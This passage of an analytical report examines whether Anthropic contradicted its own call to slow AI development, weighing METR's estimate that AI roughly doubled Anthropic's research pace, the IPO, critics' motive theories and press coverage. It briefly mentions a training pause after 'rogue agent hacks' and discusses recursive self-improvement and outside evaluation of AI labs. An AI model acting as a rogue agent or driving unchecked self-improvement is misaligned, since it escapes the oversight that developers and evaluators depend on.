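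The most consequential omission concerns METR's second report, which reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. Chan and Huamani quoted METR's criticism that the public version of the Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". AP's first version left out two other judgments from the same review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, and it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The first judgment helps Anthropic and the second helps its critics, so the omission does not favour one side, but readers did not learn that METR could find the acceleration serious and the immediate danger small.

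### How Anthropic responded

AP first reported that Anthropic "did not immediately comment". By the time KSL updated its copy at 2:50 that afternoon, AP had replaced that line with a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards its models need. In a long post on X, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

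McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. He also distinguished METR's assessment from the evaluators Anthropic was bringing in under its commitment to pacing the frontier, and said the assessment showed why such evaluators were a good idea. As AP and Brinsa report the post, he responded to METR's findings and the complaint about redactions, but not to the charge that Anthropic was acting against its own call to slow down.

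Anthropic came closer to answering that charge a month later, in correspondence with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, had written to the company on 27 November about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the findings were serious and that the company broadly agreed with them. She wrote that the increasing speed of progress across the industry "is why" Amodei had asked companies in September to pace the frontier.

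White was replying to an MP, and her letter does not mention AP, Xataka or any other outlet, though its explanation of Amodei's call is a direct alternative to "despite". The timing gives her some support, because Amodei had given that reason in the essay itself. But his reason for calling for a slowdown does not explain why Anthropic kept up its own pace in the meantime, which was the point of the headlines with "but" and "despite". On that, White answered that the company had begun taking voluntary steps in recent months.

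She declined to give the committee the unredacted report. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but saw no reason why a parliamentary committee could not read it in confidence. He asked Anthropic to send the unredacted report by 11 December.

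## The critics' position: Anthropic does not act on its own warning

Anthropic's critics object to different things. Some say it is inconsistent because it warns about the pace of AI without slowing its own work. Others suspect a commercial motive behind the warning. A third group shares Amodei's fear and blames every leading company for continuing anyway. Each criticism needs different evidence, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

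### Inconsistency

The inconsistency charge has four premises:

1. Amodei believes that AI is improving dangerously fast.
2. Anyone who believes this should stop adding to the danger if the cost is bearable.
3. Anthropic could slow its own work at a bearable cost.
4. Anthropic has not done so.

A critic who accepts all four need not think Amodei is lying, since people often fail to act on sincere beliefs.

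Much of the evidence concerns money and computing power. In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Randall (2026) called the gap between Amodei's rhetoric and the company's commercial momentum "hard to ignore". He cited a report that Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months through August. Its revenue was then running at about $65 billion a year, so the commitments equaled roughly eight years of revenue at that rate.

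Fortune (2026) reports that in February Anthropic also dropped a safety pledge that had committed it to something similar to the pause it discussed in June.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told CNBC that in a "genuine" slowdown, the companies would give up their share sales, use no more computing power and train no more models, but "that's not what they're saying".

Luria's standard is too strict as a test of consistency, because Amodei asked for slower improvement, not an end to training. The computing commitments are also weaker evidence than their size suggests, because Anthropic made them before Amodei published his essay and needs computing power to serve customers as well as to train models. The abandoned pledge seems more damaging, since it concerned what Anthropic itself would do.

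Anthropic's defenders mostly dispute the third premise, arguing that a company that slows down alone just falls behind. They can also dispute the fourth. Ten days before the essay, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company also disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model, to guard against theft.

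*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay about the June paper and the planned share sale, tells readers to "resist the hypocrisy reading". It argues that Anthropic paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions.

These examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not that it was willing to slow down. METR found that the company's overall pace of progress had nearly doubled anyway. The charge is therefore hard to dismiss if the critic asks only for a modest slowdown.

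### Should Anthropic have postponed its share sale?

In September, the same complaint led to questions about the IPO. The Economist asked whether Anthropic should "press pause" on it, in an article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* (2026) and later in La Nación. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) warned that investors' demands could conflict with safety warnings from inside the industry. In Spain, Millán's *La salida a Bolsa de Anthropic* (2026) described the listing as caught between pressure from investors and risks that included human extinction.

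The case for waiting is that public shareholders might make it harder to slow down later. A listed company has to explain a delayed model to the whole market, rather than to a few large backers as a private company can, and its staff also watch the share price.

On the other side, Anthropic needed the money. Its president, Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister), said in June that training models was extremely capital-intensive and that public markets were well suited to financing it, according to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* (roughly, "Anthropic: high computing costs are the main reason for the IPO"). Private investors also expect a return, so staying private would not have freed the company from commercial pressure. Postponing the sale would have slowed its models only if Anthropic had then run short of money for computing power.

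Critics could point to OpenAI, which had apparently made the opposite choice. Arjona wrote in his newsletter's subtitle that OpenAI "parks" its IPO, which is partly true. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Pressed on the date, he replied, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

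OpenAI had only postponed its listing, though, and Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, found that the 2027 date had been around for months, with at least three explanations. OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, when it was ready. In June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma adds that OpenAI was also weighing the performance of SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after its IPO and then tumbled. Safety was cited after these other reasons.

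Stan notes that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. But OpenAI gave up little by ruling out a year it was already expected to miss, so its decision is poor evidence that it took safety more seriously than Anthropic did. The decision does weaken one excuse for Anthropic to hurry its listing, because Fortune had described the two companies in June as racing to list first, and by mid-September Anthropic no longer had a rival.

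The most formal request for a delay came in October from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds. He wrote to Amodei citing growing concern about safety. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had himself called for a slowdown. Levine argued that caution should apply to the timing of the IPO as well as the pace of innovation, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026; roughly, "New York City comptroller asks Anthropic to delay its IPO until AI risks are better controlled").

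New York City's comptroller wanted Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had fully and openly answered the concerns it had raised itself. The city's stake was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* (roughly, "Report: New York City comptroller urges Anthropic to pause its IPO"). Anthropic contacted him that week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), and filed its S-1 ten days later.

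### Commercial motive

Critics suspect a commercial motive because a slowdown, or even just the call for one, would benefit Anthropic. They reason that companies tend to say what benefits them, so the benefit probably explains the call, at least in part. The generalization about companies is the weak step, because almost anything a company says in public benefits it somehow. Critics need to identify a particular benefit and show that it mattered, and they have proposed three.

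One is relief for strained finances, which Xataka suggested in September. The idea has some merit. Each developer spends heavily on training because the others do, so an agreement to slow down would let all of them spend less without losing ground. The $517 billion in commitments and Daniela Amodei's remarks about capital show that the bills are large.

But Anthropic would still have to pay what it had committed, and slower progress could reduce the revenue it needs to do so. By Randall's figures, that revenue had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025. The record share sale then raised tens of billions more without any slowdown. Financial strain is still possible, and the theory's mechanism is plausible, but so far there is little evidence for it.

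A more common accusation is that Anthropic wants to hold back its rivals. David Sacks has accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules written in its own favour, which Anthropic rejects. 杨 reports that Sacks warned such efforts could suppress cheaper open-source models. In September, Sacks supported slowing down but spoke of a "cartel", according to Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026), an article on a French site that checks AI companies' promises.

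Le Recul notes that in the same week, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) scored 98% as high as OpenAI's best model in a new ranking, at 1.4% of the price. The next day, the Financial Times reported that Latham & Watkins, a large American law firm, was buying its own servers to adapt open models. If customers can do that, Anthropic has good reason to worry about its prices.

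It is less clear that Amodei's proposal would help Anthropic. A speed limit on frontier development would restrain the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. It would protect Anthropic only if it also bound those followers, or came with testing and paperwork that a trillion-dollar company can afford and a small one cannot. Sacks's theory therefore depends on the details of the rules Anthropic asks for, and the September essay gave few.

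The remaining theory is that the warning is advertising, because investors will pay for a product powerful enough to frighten its own makers. Fortune raised the possibility in June that talk of a pause was also a way to stir up hype before the IPO. The timing fits, as Anthropic published its June paper days after filing confidentially for the share sale. Luria did not think investors would necessarily treat calls for a slowdown as bad news.

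Share prices are mixed evidence for the theory that Amodei's warning is advertising. AI-related stocks around the world fell on the Monday after his essay, which counts against the theory, although Anthropic itself had no share price yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. That fits the theory better, but investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

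Together, these theories do not make a stronger one, because evidence for one can count against another. If Anthropic needed to spend less, it was in a poor position to promise investors rapid growth, and if it was advertising its lead, a real slowdown would have put that lead at risk.

The listing made Anthropic's seven co-founders billionaires and most of its 5,300 employees at least millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), although the shares fell below the offer price within days. Blakeley (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us*, complained that the founders and bankers were guaranteed a payday while everyone else bore the risks. Dario Amodei was reportedly due to sell about $250 million in shares. Money on this scale is an obvious reason to keep developing AI and to list the company, but it does much less to explain why he would call for a slowdown.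 It therefore supports the charge of inconsistency better than the theory that the warning was a sales pitch.

### Why a motive would not make the warning false

Even if a memo showed that Anthropic published the September essay to raise its share price, that would not change how fast AI models are improving or whether anyone can control them. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy.

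Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears "deeply valid", and also wondered whether the industry found it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems. Arjona gave the older example of Fabius, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by refusing to fight him. The historian Livy was unsure whether Fabius delayed by temperament or as a tactic, but had no doubt that the delay saved Rome.

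Critics deserve scrutiny too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, he told Fox News that he had not worked with outside organisations on his announcement. According to Le Recul, the website Pirate Wires reported that a public relations agency was seeking an interview for him that same day. Neither Coxon nor the agency answered Pirate Wires before it published. If the report is right, it is a reason to doubt his account of how he went public, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

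A motive still matters when people have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. (All the numbers here are invented.) A company with nothing to gain might issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. A company that profits from alarm might issue one 95% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate to only about 61%. The profit motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety.

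The share sale could also make Anthropic's warning more credible, if a company about to sell shares has more reason to play down a danger than to exaggerate it. Amodei admitted that incidents like OpenAI's had occurred at Anthropic, the sort of statement a self-interested company would rather leave out. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives does the most damage to claims that outsiders cannot check, such as its own productivity figures or its reasons for redacting METR's evidence.

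### Critics who share Amodei's fear

Mowshowitz does not dispute the warning. He thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If it came that soon, he thinks it would probably kill everyone, though it might go well. "We could stop the labs," he wrote. "The labs could choose to stop." His complaint applies to OpenAI and the other leading developers as much as to Anthropic.

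Some of the critics' premises come from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Randall reported. He put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The critics add the moral premise that nobody may expose everyone else to such a risk without their consent, even if a rival would do it anyway. They conclude that every company building such systems should stop.

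This argument does not depend on Anthropic being hypocritical or greedy. It would be just as strong if Anthropic followed its own policies exactly and gave the proceeds of the IPO to charity.

More than 100 protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

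Amodei's answer is a strategy he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for everyone. He considers a complete pause unrealistic and undesirable. His argument depends on Anthropic's participation lowering the chance of catastrophe, say from 12% to 10% (these numbers are invented). Anthropic would then make everyone safer by taking part in a terrible gamble. If its competition instead speeds up other companies and raises the chance to 14%, it makes everyone less safe, however careful it is.

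Nobody has measured which is the case. OpenAI's promise to copy Anthropic on embedded evaluators slightly supports Amodei's case. Some of the researchers who broke with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, and METR's finding at least shows that Anthropic is not reluctantly trailing the others. Neither set of numbers will persuade people who object on principle to imposing such a risk.

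According to Le Recul's chronology, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models on 25 September, with no date for resuming. If so, a leading company can choose to stop alone, and Anthropic's demand that others slow down too was partly met. But a suspension without outside verification does not meet the condition Anthropic set in June, and its value depends on how long it lasts.

Mowshowitz, one of these critics, also wrote "Kudos to Anthropic" for allowing METR's investigation, and he accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all. He then suggested that Congress should demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

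### What each charge predicts

The charges are worth separating partly because they lead to different expectations about what Anthropic does.

| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Anthropic keeps its pace, or takes only steps that cost it little | It accepts a substantial delay that rivals do not match |
| Motive: strained finances | Its accounts show a shortage of cash, and it uses a slowdown to cut spending | It has ample cash and keeps spending |
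| Motive: holding back rivals | It seeks rules that weigh more on small and open-weight developers | It seeks rules that weigh most on itself and other leaders |
| Motive: advertising | Its warnings fade once it has sold the shares | It keeps warning, and admits faults that could lower the price |
| Shared fear | Development continues towards recursive self-improvement despite Anthropic's safety steps | Rivals copy those steps, and the overall risk falls |

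A short voluntary delay would not show whether Anthropic's warning is sincere or advertising. A company might announce one for publicity, but a sincere company that feared losing its lead might do the same. Mowshowitz would consider such a delay far too little. A long delay would be more informative, as would a proposal for rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed a test for investors that critics could also use. The filing shows who at Anthropic can pause a release, and Sharma asks whether they would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's revenue was growing in 2026, so the question may not be answered for some time.

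## How much Anthropic's progress sped up, and whether that contradicts the call

The charge that Anthropic ignores its own warning relies on METR's figure, as does part of Amodei's defence. How well the figure supports either argument depends on how METR produced it and which months it covers.

### What METR saw and who paid

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR interviewed staff and saw records that AI companies normally keep private. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, when it practises tasks and adjusts to the score of each attempt). It also includes training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, studies of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica also mentions employee surveys.

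METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, so the scores for those models come from Anthropic. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it expected. METR did have some direct knowledge of Anthropic's products, because it had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its public release.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR's donors in effect paid for the staff. On 14 August, two days after the work began, METR announced it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement.

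METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny reports. Interests like these might make an evaluator lenient, but it is hard to say whether leniency would raise or lower the reported factor, because a high one would embarrass Anthropic while it calls for a slowdown but make it look good before its share sale.

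### How AECI turns many benchmarks into one number

A single benchmark cannot track AI progress for long, because it barely distinguishes between models that fail nearly every problem or between models that solve nearly every one. The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this, and Anthropic adapted it into AECI.

Both indexes use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, from the scores alone. In a common version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

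score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, one two units above 88%, and one three units above 95%. The step from zero to one unit adds 23 percentage points and the step from two to three adds only 7, but both count as the same gain in ability.

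A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. No model has to take every test, and models from different years can share a scale as long as enough tests overlap. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online page of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal tests overlap little with Epoch's public ones, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public one.

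The formula also explains why METR worried that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the models solve almost all of them. Near the top of the scale, a tiny difference in score means a large difference in estimated ability, so a few faulty questions can change the estimate a lot. The index also depends more and more on the tests that are still hard.

A steady rise in AECI points corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A point is therefore not a fixed amount of usefulness. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, not that each new model is twice as useful as it would have been.

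### How METR estimated the change of speed

To measure speed, METR needed a date for each score. For the internal models it used the day when most Anthropic employees got access, according to Brinsa, which puts models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The usual way to detect acceleration is then to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, here October 2025:

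- before the date, AECI = *a* + *b* × *t*
- after it, AECI = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time, *T* is October 2025, *b* is the earlier slope and *c* is the later one. The acceleration factor is *c* divided by *b*, which METR estimates at 1.9. The current trend is about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading of METR's graph, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

A factor of 1.9 means twelve months now bring as much progress as 22.8 months did before (12 × 1.9). The table shows the same conversion for the other estimates Bot Mutiny reports.

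| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 | 16 or 36 |

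The 95% interval covers only the scatter of the models around the two lines, and assumes that METR chose the right models and the right kind of trend. When METR changed such choices, the factor fell as low as 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration. But the factor was above 1 in every version, which is better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling.

With unreleased models included, the estimate rose to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The public models alone can be used to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models in 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz considered that argument valid until the unreleased models appeared on the graph.

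The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In a study of AI capabilities in general, Epoch AI compared a single straight line, a line with one bend, several kinds of curve, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and for other models. It allowed the bend only if the better fit justified the added complexity. This was sensible because an analyst who picks the bend after looking at the data tends to find one.

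dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph under different assumptions. A sudden jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos, the factor is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that METR is right about the current rate but that the factor was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026, and that all of this might still be noise, since the error bars are very wide.

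### Why the factor falls to 1.4 with other companies included

METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the earlier slope too low and the factor of 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make 1.4 the misleading figure.

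Chan and Huamani say Anthropic may have understated its previous progress. This looks like a loose version of the first reading, which does not accuse the company of misreporting.

A recent comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread (nostalgebraist, 2024), offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. According to the comment, the progress of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Including OpenAI's models therefore makes the trend before October 2025 steeper, so the change afterwards looks smaller. If this is right, 1.9 and 1.4 could both be correct, because the first describes Anthropic alone and the second describes the industry, where OpenAI had already sped up.

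### Why METR ruled out training compute

METR, which had Anthropic's records of training compute, wrote that it was "confident that the acceleration was not due to" compute growing faster than before. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier slope includes the effect of that steady growth. Compute could therefore explain the steeper slope only if its growth had sped up.

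That leaves room for a one-off effect, because a company's compute can grow at the same long-run rate while it uses unusually little on one model and unusually much on the next. dprkay first took METR's statement as a reason to reject a jump at Mythos, then noticed that it might rule out only faster compute growth as the cause of the steeper slope. dprkay found it hard to believe there was no jump, given how much better the first Mythos model was than the Opus model that followed it. METR's compute data could settle this, but outsiders do not have it.

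### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

If AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as METR guesses, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models roughly 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. The current pace is 0.9 above the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the recent pace and not to the whole year since October.

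METR reached the 80% by judgment, based on evidence that included interviews, surveys, measurements of AI's effect on the work, and the rejection of compute as a cause. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution. METR, which saw the redacted material, says that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. EconoTimes fairly summarized the public case when it wrote that METR had "cited no decisive evidence" for AI as the main cause.

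Interviews are a weak basis for such a judgment, because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks part of the error came from the programmers' inexperience with the tools, which would not apply at Anthropic.

Kwa had made a different estimate in July, starting from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a researcher's output is then multiplied by 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83. The result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes.

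Research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which labour is raised to the power of 0.55. That gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times the old pace of research. This is close to METR's 1.9, and Kwa published it four months earlier.

The match is encouraging, but it depends on uncertain assumptions. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same result, so Kwa divided the eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough figure from the earlier experiment, and got about 4.4. When he also allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, the researchers' gain fell to between 1.84 and 2.08. By the same formula, research would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before. Kwa notes that the gain could also be higher, since AI helps with more than code, and that colleagues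 at METR disagree with him.

Kwa's figures look much lower than Cotra's rough tenfold, partly because Kwa estimates how fast research goes, while Cotra works out how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double.

Hiring is another possible cause of the speedup. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. A third, identified only as L, favoured a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted. METR evidently heard these views and still considered AI the main cause, but outsiders cannot check how it weighed them.

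nostalgebraist raises the most serious objection to the 80%. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 was about as large and as sudden as Anthropic's in 2025, and nobody attributed it to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If Anthropic adopted the same technique a year later, it would show the same bend at a later date, and AI need not have caused it. The industry as a whole, nostalgebraist adds, has not sped up twice and reached four times its original pace. Each of the two companies has doubled its speed once.

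This explanation fits the public scores well and agrees with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But Claude now writes most of the code for Anthropic's staff, and it would be odd if that had no effect on how fast they improve models. A one-time technique should raise the slope once and leave it there, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, while if AI is the cause, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models get better. dprkay suspects that the factor rose from about 1.5 to about 2 during 2026, which would point to AI, but the data are too noisy to settle the question.

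### Bottlenecks

METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains most clearly what this implies. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could set off runaway progress in AI, divides the feedback loop behind such progress into three links: better models do more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed.

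On the second link, some economists expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out almost any gain in labour. Davidson thinks this has been refuted, because labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress while compute grew as before. A shortage could still limit progress later, which he always found more plausible. But his argument depends on METR being right that AI caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right that it came mainly from a new technique, it is much weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

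Davidson also became slightly more confident in the third link, from effort to better models, because some of the recent gains came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning. Overall, he became much more inclined to expect AI to take over AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect runaway progress once it does.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled on those while its models improved more slowly at work that no program can grade. This is a real possibility because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score each attempt.

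In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam gives some evidence that AI progress on benchmarks can differ from progress on real work. He compared time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

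Naam's comparison involves other companies, and progress on real work could have doubled in speed even if ability there is lower. But the slower growth at OpenAI is a reason not to assume that progress sped up as much everywhere as it did on benchmarks. If progress on real work has sped up less, Amodei's warning is less urgent, though his company is also doing less of what he warned about.

### How outside researchers received the estimate

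Most of the researchers who commented took the estimate seriously, and several had expected a lower one. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that its expectations biased the estimate. The staff who worked on the assessment did not all agree, however; Brinsa reports that "most" of them judged a doubling likely.

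Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had put the speed-up factor at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, in the system card for Opus 5.5. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

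METR's number is far from enough to support these forecasts. The factor of 1.9 is an average speed over a year, and the speed will not necessarily double again. The extrapolation holds only if each new model speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. METR found no clear obstacle to that in the coming year, but that is weak evidence for any particular date.

Even people who doubt METR's explanation mostly accept that Anthropic sped up, which is useful for judging the alleged contradiction. nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic's slope roughly doubled, and that this is visible in Epoch's public index without AECI or the internal models. The sceptics dispute what caused the speed-up and whether it will continue.

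### Whether the finding contradicts the call

METR's estimate gives little support to the accusation that Anthropic sped up after Amodei asked for a slowdown, because it covers too little time after his September essay. Only about seven of the 56 weeks from the start of October 2025 to the end of METR's work came after the essay.

Suppose Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the old rate until the essay and at the old rate afterwards. The average over the 56 weeks would be (49 × 1.9 + 7 × 1) / 56, or about 1.8. If the models had stopped improving on 12 September, the average would still be about 1.7. Both figures lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate could not have detected even a complete halt.

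Looking only at the last seven weeks would not help much, because a return to the old pace would have been hard to tell apart from the ordinary difference between two versions of a model. At 29 points a year, AECI rises by about 4 points in seven weeks, compared with about 2 at the old rate. On METR's graph, as dprkay noticed, an internal model twice differs by 1.6 or 1.7 points from a public one with the same date.

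Training also takes time, so a model that staff received in October 2026 mostly reflects decisions and discoveries made before the essay. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements may take three to six months to show up. Even if Anthropic had cut its research sharply on the day Amodei published, its scores would probably have kept rising for a while.

METR's finding therefore does not show whether Anthropic heeded the call to slow down. The company's defenders can argue that progressing twice as fast does not prove it failed to slow down, but they cannot use the timing as proof of restraint.

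The finding supports Amodei's claim that AI was starting to speed up its own development, including at Anthropic. But that support depends largely on METR being right about the cause of the faster progress as well as the speed. If Anthropic merely caught up with a technique that OpenAI already had, its models are still improving quickly, but that improvement is much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement.

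Anthropic's faster pace, whatever caused it, is enough for Amodei's critics to argue that the company helps drive the problem. They can add that Anthropic now seems to be setting the pace, since nostalgebraist finds that it is moving faster than OpenAI and has overtaken it at the frontier. Anthropic therefore has some lead to give up, and its rivals have a faster pace to try to match.

Both sides can therefore accept the speed that METR measured and still disagree about what the company could and should have done about it.

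METR, or another evaluator with the same access, could narrow this down later by adding a second bend to the trend line at the date of the essay and estimating a separate slope for later models. If Anthropic went back to its old pace, AECI would fall behind the current trend by a little over one point a month. After six months the gap would be about 7 points, well above the differences between versions. Allowing for training time, a useful answer could come around the middle of 2027.

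The slope alone would not be enough to tell whether Anthropic was holding back. It might fall because research got harder or the benchmarks ran out of difficult problems. It might also keep rising even if the company was holding back, because better models were helping the remaining researchers more. An evaluator would need to know how much computing power Anthropic put into making models more capable, how much it put into safety, and whether the split changed after September. METR had planned to check that split. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

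Taking the same measurements at OpenAI and Google would help test the charge that Anthropic drives its rivals' pace. If Anthropic slowed down and its rivals kept their pace and overtook it, Amodei would have been right that one company's restraint mostly changes who leads. If the rivals also slowed down, with no agreement or new law to explain it, the critics would have good reason to say Anthropic had been driving their pace.

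## What Anthropic disclosed about the acceleration and what it withheld

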